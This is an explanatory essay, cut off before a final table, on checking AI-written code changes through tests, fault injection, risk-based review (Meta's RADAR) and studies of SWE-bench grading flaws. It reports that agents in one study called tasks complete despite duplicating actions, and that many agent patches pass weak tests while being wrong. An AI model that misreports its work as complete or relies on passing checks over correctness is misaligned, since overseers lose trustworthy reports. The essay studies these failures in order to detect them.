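# Verifying AI-written code changes by running them: tests, fault injection and staged release

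## What running a code change shows that reading it does not

A change, or patch, is a proposed set of edits to a program's code that a team accepts or rejects as a unit. People used to write most changes, and colleagues read them before they entered the program. AI coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands on their own, now write many of them, and reviewers have not kept up. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports from the company's own records that the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and that the amount of code in each change a person submitted roughly doubled. It attributes more than 80% of the growth to agents. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Evidence that a change is sound therefore comes more and more from running it.

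### The path of a change

People or automated checks can stop a change at several points before it reaches the user. For example, Meta's agent RACER takes a written task, such as removing unused code, and makes the edits in a sandbox (an environment sealed off from the live system). It then runs checks on the result and tries again if the program fails to build or a test fails. It submits the change for review only after these steps.

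A reviewer reads the submitted change and accepts it, asks for revisions or rejects it. The reviewer can be automated. Adams and colleagues describe three filters for changes from automated sources with a good record: fixed rules about what a change may touch, a statistical model that predicts the risk of an incident, and a language model that reads the code. Any change that fails a filter goes to a human. Changes that pass all three enter the shared code after a delay, during which a human can still reject them.

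Automated tests run before the change enters the shared code, usually on a server that builds the altered program from scratch, and a team can set that server to block any change that fails. The team releases the change to users later, often in stages. A canary, a small share of servers or users, receives the change first, so that engineers can compare its behaviour with the old version's and halt the release if something looks wrong. After full release, they watch logs and measurements and can roll back to the old version. It is important to stop a bad change early because a rollback restores the code but cannot unsend an email or undo a payment.

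### An opinion of the text and a result of running it

When a person or a language model judges a code change by reading it, the result is an opinion, which can be wrong about how the code will behave. Running the change gives a consequence signal, which is feedback from what the change did, such as a crash, a wrong total or a page that took nine seconds to load. An observed result cannot be wrong in the way a prediction can, but it covers only the run that took place, while a careful reader can reason about situations that nobody has tried.

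Language models have a particular weakness when they read code, because they learn from large collections of program text and see little of what happened when the programs ran. Jain (2026), in *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, blames this gap for fixes that look plausible but do not work. Running the code does not solve the problem by itself. In one of the dissertation's experiments, an automatic judge chose among 26 candidate changes for each of a set of real software issues. A judge that ran machine-written tests picked a successful change for 43.7% of the issues, one that scored the record of the agent's work without running anything did so for 42.8%, and the two combined reached 51.0%. Running mediocre tests therefore worked about as well as reading, and each method made up for some of the other's mistakes.

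What running a change shows depends largely on the test. A test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input, under chosen conditions, and compares the outcome with what was expected. The oracle is the part of the test that determines whether the outcome is right. It may be an assertion (a line stating what some value must be), an older version of the program whose output the new version has to match, or a count of records in a database.

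### An invented example: the double charge

The following case is invented. An online shop has a function that asks an outside payment service to charge a customer's card. The connection sometimes drops, customers see an error page, and the shop asks an agent to make the function more robust. The agent adds a retry:

```python
def charge_order(order):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return payments.charge(order.card, order.total)
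        except Timeout:
            continue
    raise PaymentFailed(order.id)
```

The code reads well. It is short, limits the number of attempts, retries only after a timeout, and ends in a clear error. But a timeout means only that no reply came. Retrying is right if the request never reached the payment service, but it charges the customer twice if the service charged the card and its reply was lost.

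Code inside the loop cannot distinguish these cases using the timeout alone. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, calls them observation-equivalent because the caller sees the same thing in both. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller sends with a request and reuses on every retry. The service carries out the request for each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original outcome. The agent's change sends no key, so the payment service cannot recognise the second request as a repeat, and sending a new key with each attempt would not fix this.

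A more cautious programmer might ask the payment service for its list of recent charges before trying again. That works if the original charge is already on the list, but fails if the request is still in transit and takes effect after the check. Li proves that no policy of checking and then retrying can be safe without a known limit on how long a request can be delayed. In Li's tests on a simulated set of services, leading models told to act exactly once duplicated an action in 0.5% of trials when only the reply was missing, and in 56% when the request was still under way. Once every such action accepted a key, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In 90% of the trials that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete. The models in this study made the calls themselves instead of writing code to make them, so the results support the mechanism but do not show how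 often agents write a retry like the one above.

The agent in the example also writes two tests. Both replace the real payment service with test code that programmers often call a mock, which stands in for something slow, costly or unpredictable. In one test the mock accepts the charge at once. In the other it times out without charging anything, then accepts the second attempt. Both tests check that the function returns a receipt, and both pass.

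Stand-ins are common in testing, but a test that passes with one is evidence about the real service only to the extent that the two behave alike. Agents seem to use stand-ins more often than people do. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined recorded edits from 2025 in 2,168 public code repositories and found that 36% of agents' test edits added stand-ins, compared with 26% of test edits that carried no agent's name. They identified stand-ins by the names in the code and did not judge whether each was appropriate, so the gap does not show how many of the tests were bad.

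### From fault to observed failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard terms for what went wrong here. A fault is a defect in the code or its surroundings. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that someone outside can observe. In the example, the missing key is the fault, the second charge on the payment service's books is the error, and the second charge on the customer's card statement is the failure.

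A fault can lie dormant for years. It activates when execution reaches it under conditions in which it can take effect. For the missing key, those conditions are a charge that succeeds and a reply that does not arrive. Avižienis and colleagues observed that most of the faults left in large, complex software likewise depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, and are hard to reproduce.

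For a test to reveal a fault, four things have to hold, and detection fails if any one of them does not. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2019), in *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis*, name them as follows:

1. **Reach.** The test executes the faulty code.
2. **Infect.** The program's state goes wrong as a result.
3. **Expose.** The wrong state spreads to something that the test can observe.
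4. **Assert.** An oracle checks that thing.

They illustrate this with a small collection of items whose version number goes up at each insertion. They deleted the instruction that raises the number and ran the existing test, which inserts one item and asserts that the collection has size one. The test executed the damaged code, and the version stayed at 0 instead of rising to 1. The test could have read the version, but it passed because no assertion checked it.

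The same authors collected 312 cases from 15 Java projects in which they had emptied out a piece of code that the tests executed, and no test failed. In 114 cases the program's state stayed correct, typically because the test inputs were not demanding enough. In 115 the state went wrong but the error never reached the test, and in 83 the error reached the test but no assertion checked it. The misses therefore had several causes, and better assertions on the values that already reached the tests would have caught at most 83 of them. Because the authors selected cases that had escaped detection, these counts do not measure how often tests miss a fault.

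Errors can also go unnoticed in whole systems. De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, used three fault generators to plant faults in OpenStack, a software platform for running data centres. On the 37 functions that all three generators had altered, the faulty code executed in 107 of 111 runs, but only 59 of those produced a failure that any oracle detected. Some of the other 48 may have been harmless edits, since the study did not check whether each altered function behaved differently. In the failures that the study classes as silent, the platform reported success although the disk or machine it had created was unusable. Only a direct check of the resource revealed these failures, because an oracle that read only the platform's replies would have passed every such run.

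### Where the example breaks the chain

The double charge meets the first condition because the test with the timeout runs the retry. A coverage report, which lists the lines that ran, would mark the loop as tested.

The tests ran the faulty code without causing infection, which is when a fault makes the program's state incorrect. The stand-in timed out without charging anything, so the second attempt produced the only charge and the state was correct.

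Suppose someone improves the stand-in so that it accepts the charge and then drops the reply. There are now two charges, but the function still returns a single valid receipt, so a test that checks only the receipt passes. The test catches the fault only if the stand-in keeps a list of the charges it accepted and the test asserts that the list holds exactly one charge for the order. Li graded agents against a similar record, a ledger of every action that had taken effect, and counted a duplicate charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it.

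A programmer could also spoil the assertion by comparing the number of charges with the number of attempts the function made. If it made two attempts and two charges, the test would pass, because the expected value comes from the code being tested. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, found this problem in an air traffic simulator. A planted fault made the aircraft fly a waiting loop about 24% too narrow, and the test allowed a deviation of only 6%. The test still passed because it calculated the expected width by calling the simulator's own function at the same wrong speed. When Canedo took the expected width from published flight procedure instead, the tests caught 8 more of 46 planted faults. This is one system, written and tested by one person, but the reasoning applies to other software too.

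The agent's two tests produced a false acceptance, meaning that they passed a wrong change. A check's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong changes that it passes. A false rejection is the opposite mistake, and its rate is the share of correct changes that the check fails. If the agent repaired its change by sending one key per order and repeating it on each retry, a test that requires exactly one call to the payment service would falsely reject the repaired version whenever a retry took place, because it counts calls instead of charges. The probability that a passing change is correct depends on both rates and on the share of submitted changes that were wrong.

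### The checks in order

| Check | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Sorting by risk | Does a person need to read this change, or can automated evidence decide? |
| Existing tests | Does the change break behaviour that someone has already thought to test? |
| New tests aimed at the change | Does the new code behave correctly in cases that the existing tests leave out? |
| Faults planted in the code | Would the tests fail if the code were wrong? |
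| Failures injected into the running system | Does the system still do the right thing when a reply goes missing or a server stops? |
| Staged release | Does the change behave as well as the old version for a small share of real users? |

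## Sorting changes by risk and deciding which a person must read

A team that cannot read every change has to choose which ones to read, based on how likely each change is to be wrong and how much harm it would do if it were. A short edit to payment code is riskier than a new comment in a file because it can bring a service down, or charge customers twice without setting off any alarm. Meta makes this choice automatically for as many as 25,000 changes a day, using a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, "diff" being Meta's word for a change).

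### The stages of RADAR

RADAR begins with the source of a change, because a source with a clean record is a better bet than an unknown one. Adams and colleagues describe four routes, with these default conditions:

| Source of the change | Review of each change | Limit on the risk score | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that applies a fixed edit | None | None | Engineers have approved the program |
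| Program that uses a language model | Automated | Safest 20% | Engineers have vetted its configuration |
| Agent working from a stored prompt | Automated | Safest 20%, or 50% with a good record | 60 days without an incident, daily cap |
| Person | Automated | Safest 5% | Suitable role and experience, an on-call team |

A program that renames a function everywhere it occurs does the same thing each time, so engineers review the program once and don't review its output. Agents behave less consistently. RACER, the Meta agent described earlier, works from stored prompts called runbooks, each written for one kind of task, and Meta keeps a separate record for each runbook. To qualify to skip human review, a runbook must have gone 60 days without causing a production incident (a failure in the live service), and few of its changes may have been rejected by human reviewers or reverted (removed after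 entering the shared code). Engineers permanently bar some runbooks that have caused incidents or that touch sensitive areas. They also bar any runbook whose name contains certain words, including "test", so that a person reviews any change an agent makes to the test machinery.

The strictest limit applies to changes that people write. If one of these changes passes, its author can merge it into the shared code immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If it also passes a second, tighter round, it may not need the later review either.

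RADAR next applies the three filters described earlier. The fixed rules exclude open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley law on financial reporting, and anything that requires additional review. RADAR then compares the change's risk score with the limit for its source. Each organisation within Meta can set its own limits, and one has loosened its limit for automated sources so much that the score effectively no longer filters their changes.

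The language model checks each edit against two lists. The safe list includes removal of unused code, formatting, logging, new tests and "defensive programming additions". The risk list includes large structural changes, logic errors, slow code and security holes. The model can accept a change only if every edit is on the safe list, none is on the risk list and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

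The retry in the invented shop example shows how this stage could fail. It is a small edit that handles an error, so it looks like defensive programming, and a model whose review does not cover lost replies could accept it with high confidence. The fixed rules would protect the shop better if someone had marked the payment code as needing additional review.

The last stage before a change enters the shared code is what Adams and colleagues call deterministic validation, though they give few details of it. For changes that people write, they require the automated build and test results to be in an allowed state. The earlier stages examine the text of the change and the history of its source without running the change, although RACER runs its own checks before submitting one.

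### Predicting which changes cause outages

The risk score comes from a model that Meta trained on its own outages. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) used 855,282 past changes, 1,981 of which had caused a severe outage, and tested the model on 181,052 later changes, 305 of which had caused one. Their labels are unusually good because experts at Meta trace each severe outage to its cause, whereas most research in this field guesses which change caused the problem from the later fix.

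A team at Meta compared two main approaches. The older one is a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that uses about a dozen facts, such as the number of files in the change, the author's experience with them and earlier outages in the same folder. The newer one is a language model that takes the title, the edits and the author's test plan as input. The team trained it further on which past changes had caused outages. The 10% of changes that the regression ranked riskiest accounted for 27.9% of the outages, compared with 42.3% for the language model's top 10%. For the riskiest half, the figures were 84.6% and 88.5%. The language model did about as well on changes from another part of Meta that it had not trained on.

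Because outages are so rare, these results are useful for ranking changes but much less useful for judging any single one. The 10% of the test set that the language model ranked riskiest, about 18,100 changes, included 129 of the 305 outages (42.3%), so only about one flagged change in 140 had caused an outage. The safest half still contained about 35 outages. A high score can therefore justify having a person read a change, but a low score does not show that the change is correct.

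A reader who receives a flagged change also needs to know where to look. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) highlighted the two blocks of each change to which a later version of the risk model gave most weight. On average, a reader had to look at about a quarter of the changed lines, but the highlights covered the lines that experts had blamed for the outage only 53.85% of the time.

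Amazon's Prime Video has tested a similar score for deciding which changes can go out during live events, when it normally blocks all changes. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports much better figures. The model flagged 78.8% of the changes that had caused incidents, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged had caused one. But about 5% of Prime Video's changes have historically caused incidents, compared with 0.17% in Meta's test set, and flags are far more likely to be correct when bad changes are common. The figures come from past data, and the Prime Video team had not yet tried the score during a live event.

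### How much of RADAR's record is selection

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them into the shared code. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the incident rate. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. But Meta built RADAR to pick safe changes, so those changes would have had fewer incidents than the rest no matter who reviewed them.

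The earlier test of the risk score gives a rough idea of how much the score alone could explain. The safest half of changes had five to eight times fewer severe outages per change than the riskier half, and three to four times fewer than the average change. RADAR's comparison group contains both safe and risky changes, so the right figure probably lies in between. That would leave a factor of roughly 6 to 15 for everything else, or less where the stricter limits apply. This estimate is rough because the two papers cover different years and may not count incidents the same way.

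Selection probably also explains much of the remaining difference. A runbook that causes an incident is dropped, which leaves sources with clean records. The automated reviewer favours edits that seldom break anything, such as formatting and the removal of unused code. Adams and colleagues call the changes that RADAR reviews qualitatively different from those that people typically review, and they do not claim that RADAR caused the lower rates.

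The figures also look better because Adams and colleagues divided by all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including the 38% that it did not land. If every revert and incident came from a change that RADAR did land, the incident rate for its landed changes would still be very low, at about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes. Their revert rate would be much less impressive, at a little over half the rate for other changes.

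Meta later loosened RADAR's limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues say this did not reduce safety, but they don't give separate incident rates for before and after, and they did not test this claim statistically. They also report that the median time to close a change was "over 330%" shorter than with human review. A duration cannot shrink by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

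The aim of sorting is to select low-risk changes, and the figures are good evidence that Meta can pick out a large group that rarely cause incidents and that people need not read each one first. The figures do not show that the automated reviewer finds faults as well as a person does, because the same changes might have done equally well with a human reviewer or with none. Meta could test this by having people review a random sample of eligible changes and comparing the outcomes with those of the rest.

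### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

If tests caught everything a reader would, a team could accept any change that passed them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether they do in a March 2026 study using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from public Python projects. An automatic grader runs the project's tests on each proposed fix. The next section covers flaws in those tests.

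Four active maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 issues. Two of the maintainers were from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They said whether they would accept each change or ask for revisions. METR's counts for each model add up to 265 changes that had passed the grader. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them who or what had written a change.

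Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 reference patches, the changes that human developers had originally merged for the same issues. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the grader's with this adjustment and 34.9 points below without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after the adjustment.

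The maintainers also gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not fix the issue or contained a bug, and some fixed it but broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader more often than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more cases where its change did not do what the issue asked. With Claude 4 Opus, a larger share of the failures were due to code quality alone.

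The 24-point gap includes both faults in behaviour and objections to style, so it is too high an estimate of how often passing changes misbehave. A bug that the tests missed is a false acceptance, and a better test could in principle have caught it. Wordy code can behave perfectly, so no test of its behaviour will find anything wrong with it, but it makes more work for the people who maintain the program later.

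METR cautions that the study does not show that agents are unable to write acceptable changes, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after comments. The maintainers could not run the projects' tests themselves, although METR told them that the changes had passed. METR also assumed that a maintainer would reject every change that failed the grader, which proved wrong for one of the 27 issues in a small check.

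The maintainers may also have recognised some of the reference patches from their own projects. If so, they probably accepted more of them than they would have otherwise, which would make the adjusted gap too large. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and METR notes that later models might do better. Evidence that the gap was widening over time was weak, and it disappeared when METR looked only at the leading model of each period.

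### What reviewers miss

Measuring the faults that reviewers miss requires records that link reviewed changes to their later effects. Meta's outage data provide this link. In the test set of Abreu and colleagues, 305 changes passed review and every other check, then caused severe outages.

This count doesn't give the false acceptance rate of review. Calculating that rate requires the number of wrong changes reviewers received, including those they stopped, and the data contain only changes that got through. The count also leaves out faults that never caused a severe outage. We can't tell from it whether a careful reader could have seen the problem in the text of the change or whether the problem appeared only under real traffic. The test set dates from 2023, before agents wrote much of Meta's code.

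Adams and colleagues report in a footnote that experts examined all of the more recent incidents and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". They do not say whether a person had reviewed the changes involved, so the finding is hard to interpret.

*The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) studies code that looks right but fails when it is combined with the rest of the program. Mothukuri and Parizi had two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produce 336 changes for 60 tasks from ten open-source projects. They searched the changes for what they call structural failures, in which the new code contradicts something elsewhere in the project, such as when it reads a setting that no configuration file declares or relies on a field that another file never supplies.

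Their detector found 67 such failures, in about one in eight changes. Type checkers, which verify that values are the right kind of data, caught two, and the existing tests and security scanners caught none. The failure rate was by far the highest for tasks that involved several parts of a project, so those changes are good candidates for a person to read even when they are small.

But no person reviewed these changes, so the study shows only what automated checks miss, not what reviewers miss. The figure of 65 missed out of 67 covers only what the authors' own detector found, so it would leave out any failure that the tests caught and the detector overlooked. The authors also didn't run the code to see whether it broke, and a setting that is absent from the project's files may still exist on the server where the program runs. They checked all 20 findings in four of the categories by hand,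 but for the other 47 they relied on repeatedly adjusting the detector to remove false alarms.

### Fewer readers for more changes

Even if reviewers were good at finding faults, they would have to look at the change to find any. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 changes at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technical chief told staff to use AI to double their output of merged changes. Staff reached that target after ten months, and by then the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored.

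The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated reviewer examined rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and handled the extra load by approving more changes without comment.

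He and colleagues found no sign of harm in the measures they had. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are weak evidence that the lost reviews had been catching little. A revert happens only when someone notices a fault and chooses to undo the change, and the share of reverts falls whenever the total number of changes grows quickly. Developers may also have used AI for the safer tasks. He and colleagues had no data on incidents, and they claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

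Their company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and pushed hard for their use, so it may not be typical. Public projects also leave many AI-assisted changes unread. In the sample of *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged changes that a person had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI research projects, where people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for changes with such traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for most of the gap.

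### Amazon's outages and the sign-off rule

A dispute at Amazon in March 2026 concerned which changes need a more senior reader. Its shopping site had failed for some users early that month, and the company blamed a software deployment. The Financial Times then reported on a briefing note for an internal meeting about a series of outages. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which carried the story, the note described incidents with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Rogelberg (2026) writes in *‘Proceed with caution’* that the reported remedy was to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

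Amazon disputes both parts of this account. It told Rogelberg that only one of the incidents involved AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that no such sign-off rule existed. The Financial Times had seen two versions of the briefing note, and Fortune (2026) reports that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Amazon's explanations of the incident it said involved AI are hard to reconcile. In one, quoted by Fortune, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. In another, Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames systems that let a user's error spread too widely.

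The public record therefore does not establish that AI-written code caused any of the outages, and it cannot show that a senior reviewer would have prevented them. The disputed rule would have selected changes for human review based on who wrote them and with what help. Amazon also announced a 90-day reset that, as NDTV reports, requires two reviews for changes to 335 critical systems. If the cause was an engineer acting on an agent's bad advice, a rule about AI-assisted changes might have missed the change, because the engineer could have typed it by hand. A rule based on which system is being changed applies however the change was made, but it also takes up reviewers' time on harmless edits.

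## Running the existing tests and working out what a pass is worth

Most established programs come with tests that people wrote for earlier changes. Running them takes little effort and no reviewer time, and it often reveals that a change has broken something nearby. A pass is harder to interpret, because wrong changes can pass too.

### How SWE-bench grades a change

The grader behind SWE-bench is a good example of the procedure, because several research teams have gone looking for its mistakes. The full set contains 2,294 issues from 12 projects, and the 500 in SWE-bench Verified are the ones that professional developers judged to be fair tasks. An agent receives the description of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests. The grader then works as follows:

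1. It builds a fresh copy of the old program, with the versions of Python and other software that the program needs, and applies the agent's change.
2. It adds the edits that the human developers made to the project's tests when they fixed the issue.
3. It runs the test files that the developers edited.
4. It checks the fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. These show whether the change solves the problem.
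5. It checks the pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after the fix. These show whether the change has broken something that used to work.

The issue counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes. Researchers call a change that passes all its tests a "plausible patch", whether or not it is correct.

A team checking a new change can't take fail-to-pass tests from an existing fix, as SWE-bench does, because nobody has fixed the issue yet. Its existing tests can show that old behaviour survives, but usually none of them fails because of the new issue, so someone has to write one that does.

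The fresh copy matters because a test can fail for reasons unrelated to the change. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail depending on the operating system or Python version. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists results for only 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones Epoch has validated on its own machines. A team can guard against this by running its tests on the old version first. If a test already fails there, its failure on the new version is not evidence against the change.

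The grader also has to read the results correctly, which it does with a short program that searches the printed log for test names. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that this program often made mistakes. When Django, a framework for building websites, printed a test's name on one line and its description on the next, the program recorded the description, "Regression for #9362", as the name. Errors of this kind affected 271 of the 500 tasks, and correcting them showed that 79 patches the grader had passed had in fact failed. It therefore helps to check that the expected tests ran, as well as that none of them failed.

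SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers edited for the fix, so it can miss damage elsewhere. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took 877 patches by three agents that had passed SWE-bench's tests and ran all of the developers' tests on them, ignoring tests of coding style. They found that 68 patches (7.8%) failed an existing test that the reference patch passed. In one case, an agent had changed how Django encodes session data. The encoding tests passed, but a test in another file showed that the existing decoding function could not handle the result.

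### Tests that vary by chance

Flaky tests pass on one run and fail on the next although the code is the same. They may depend on timing, the order the tests run in or a random number. Even rare failures add up in a large suite. If each of 1,000 tests fails by chance once in 10,000 runs, a correct change will fail about one full run in ten.

Wang and colleagues dealt with this by taking each test that had counted against a patch, running it 20 more times on the reference patch, and discarding it if it ever failed. This works well for very unstable tests. A test that fails by chance 20% of the time has only about a 1% probability of passing all 20 runs. But one that fails 5% of the time has a 36% probability of passing them all and staying in the suite.

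Many teams rerun a failed test and accept the change if the test passes on the second or third run. This keeps random failures from blocking correct changes, but it also lets through changes that cause intermittent failures. If a faulty change makes a test fail half the time, and the team requires only one pass in three runs, the change gets in 87.5% of the time.

It is safer to run the doubtful test many times on both the old and new versions and compare how often it fails. A test that fails once in 20 runs on each version is probably just unstable. If it never fails on the old version but fails ten times on the new one, the change almost certainly caused the failures.

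### The probability that a passing change is correct

Suppose agents submit 100 changes and 60 of them are correct. The tests pass 95% of the correct changes and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 57 correct changes and 8 wrong ones pass, so 57 of the 65 passing changes, or about 88%, are correct.

Now suppose that only 20 of the 100 changes are correct and the tests are the same. Then 19 correct changes pass, along with 16 of the 80 wrong ones, so a passing change is correct only 54% of the time.

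The general formula uses three quantities. Let *c* be the share of submitted changes that are correct, *a* the share of correct changes that pass, and *f* the false acceptance rate. Then:

```
                               c × a
P(correct | pass)  =  ───────────────────────
                       c × a  +  (1 − c) × f
```

The same formula is simpler in terms of odds. A pass multiplies the odds that a change is correct by *a*/*f*, which is 4.75 in this example. Odds of 3 to 2 become about 7 to 1, while odds of 1 to 4 become only a little better than even.

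By the same formula, reducing false acceptance from 20% to 5% would raise the worth of a pass from 88% to 97% in the first case and from 54% to 83% in the second. Eliminating false rejection would add less than two percentage points in either case.

False rejection makes a failure less informative much more than it does a pass. In the first case, 35 changes fail and only 3 of them are correct. If the tests passed only 70% of correct changes, 84% of passing changes would still be correct, but so would 18 of the 50 failing changes. A team would waste time repairing good code or learn to ignore its tests.

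### Measuring how many passing changes are wrong

Most studies of SWE-bench report the share of passing patches that are wrong. Subtracting this share from 100% gives the probability that a passing patch is correct. The false acceptance rate is a different measure, the share of wrong patches that pass. Wang and colleagues found that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong, so the probability that a passing patch is correct is at most about 92% for the agents they studied. It is probably lower, since a wrong patch can pass every test that the developers wrote.

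To find more of the wrong patches, they compared each patch with the reference patch. If the reference is right, a wrong patch must behave differently from it in at least one situation. They gave a language model, GPT-4o mini, both patches and asked it for tests that pass with one and fail with the other. It found such tests for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of those had passed all of the developers' own tests.

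A difference is not necessarily a fault, so 77 of the 260 were inspected by hand. Of these, 22 were judged wrong and 4 correct, and the other 51 could not be decided.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a program that does algebra. SymPy gave an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The developers corrected the check. The agent made SymPy skip the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also allowed coordinates that really were imaginary.

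Many of the undecided cases depended on something the issue did not mention. For example, Matplotlib, a charting library, could not save certain figures because one component, the canvas, could not be written to the file. An agent's patch left the canvas out and did not restore it when the figure was loaded, whereas the reference patch kept it available. The only request in the issue was that saving should work, so either behaviour might be acceptable.

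Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample that about 11% of all the plausible patches were wrong, counting every undecided case as correct. If all the undecided cases were wrong, the figure would be about 31%. Uncertainty about what the issues required therefore accounts for a gap of about 20 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate.

Of the 22 patches that were certainly wrong, 11 broke something that had worked before and 6 solved only part of the problem. In 8 of the 22, the fault came from a change in behaviour that the reference patch did not make, so extra edits are a good place to look first.

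The three agents, CodeStory, Learn-by-Interact and OpenHands, scored between 53% and 62% on SWE-bench Verified, well below the scores of a year later. The UTBoost study covers the same generation, with 45 agents from the December 2024 leaderboard. It used GPT-4o to write additional tests, examined every case in which a patch and the reference behaved differently, and concluded that the tests for 26 of the 500 tasks were too weak. On those 26 tasks, 92 of the 584 passing patches (15.7%) were wrong. This rate does not apply to the other 474 tasks, where the study found no weakness.

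In a typical example, a function had to fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test removed the horizontal and vertical values from the same rows. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from each list separately, which works when the gaps are in the same rows, as they are in that test. When only one list has a gap, the lists end up with different lengths and the function stops with an error.

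### What stronger tests found in newer agents

The small number of weak tasks that UTBoost found reflects the limits of the tests GPT-4o wrote more than the quality of SWE-bench. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author, used GPT-5 to write harder tests and ran them on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 agents that led the leaderboard at the end of 2025. The models behind these agents included Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2. The UTBoost tests rejected 105 of these patches, while the SWE-ABS tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%), spread over 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

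The model first wrote tests for the issue, including its unusual cases, and then tests for any related lines of code that had not yet run. The second group raised the number of tasks with at least one rejected patch only from 190 to 198. The model then wrote subtly wrong versions of the reference patch that still passed the tests, and new tests to catch them, which raised the number to 251. Running more of the code had found little because the weakness was mostly in what the tests checked.

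The main example comes from Django, which can open PostgreSQL's command-line tool. The task was to make Django pass the database password to the tool in an environment variable called PGPASSWORD. Python requires environment variables to be text, so the reference patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five of the agents' patches left out this conversion. They passed the original tests, which used only text passwords, but failed a new test that used a number.

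This example is less clear than it looks. A developer who had stored a numeric password would certainly run into the error, but the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so Wang and colleagues might well have put these patches in their undecided group.

The authors also classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand:

| Kind of error | Patches out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 47 |
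| Incomplete fix | 35 |
| Wrong type of data | 7 |
| Empty or extreme input handled wrongly | 6 |
| Count or position off by one | 1 |
| Other | 4 |

An agent made a logic error in Django's "Save as new" button, which creates a new record and should therefore appear for anyone with permission to add records. The agent's version required permission to both add and change records, so users who could only add them never saw the button. The original tests included no such user. In an incomplete fix, an agent typically repairs the case described in the issue and overlooks other places where the same problem occurs.

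Slips such as off-by-one errors were rare in the sample, though this may be partly because the original tests had already caught them. To find the errors in the two largest groups, a tester has to work out what the program should do in cases the issue doesn't specify. METR's maintainers likewise rejected many changes that passed the tests, though some of their objections were about style.

### False acceptance depends on who wrote the change

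The SWE-ABS results suggest that a false acceptance rate is not a fixed property of a set of tests. Yu and colleagues also applied their tests to a range of models that used a simple command line. The last two columns of this table follow from the resulting scores if we treat the stricter tests as correct and count every failed attempt as wrong.

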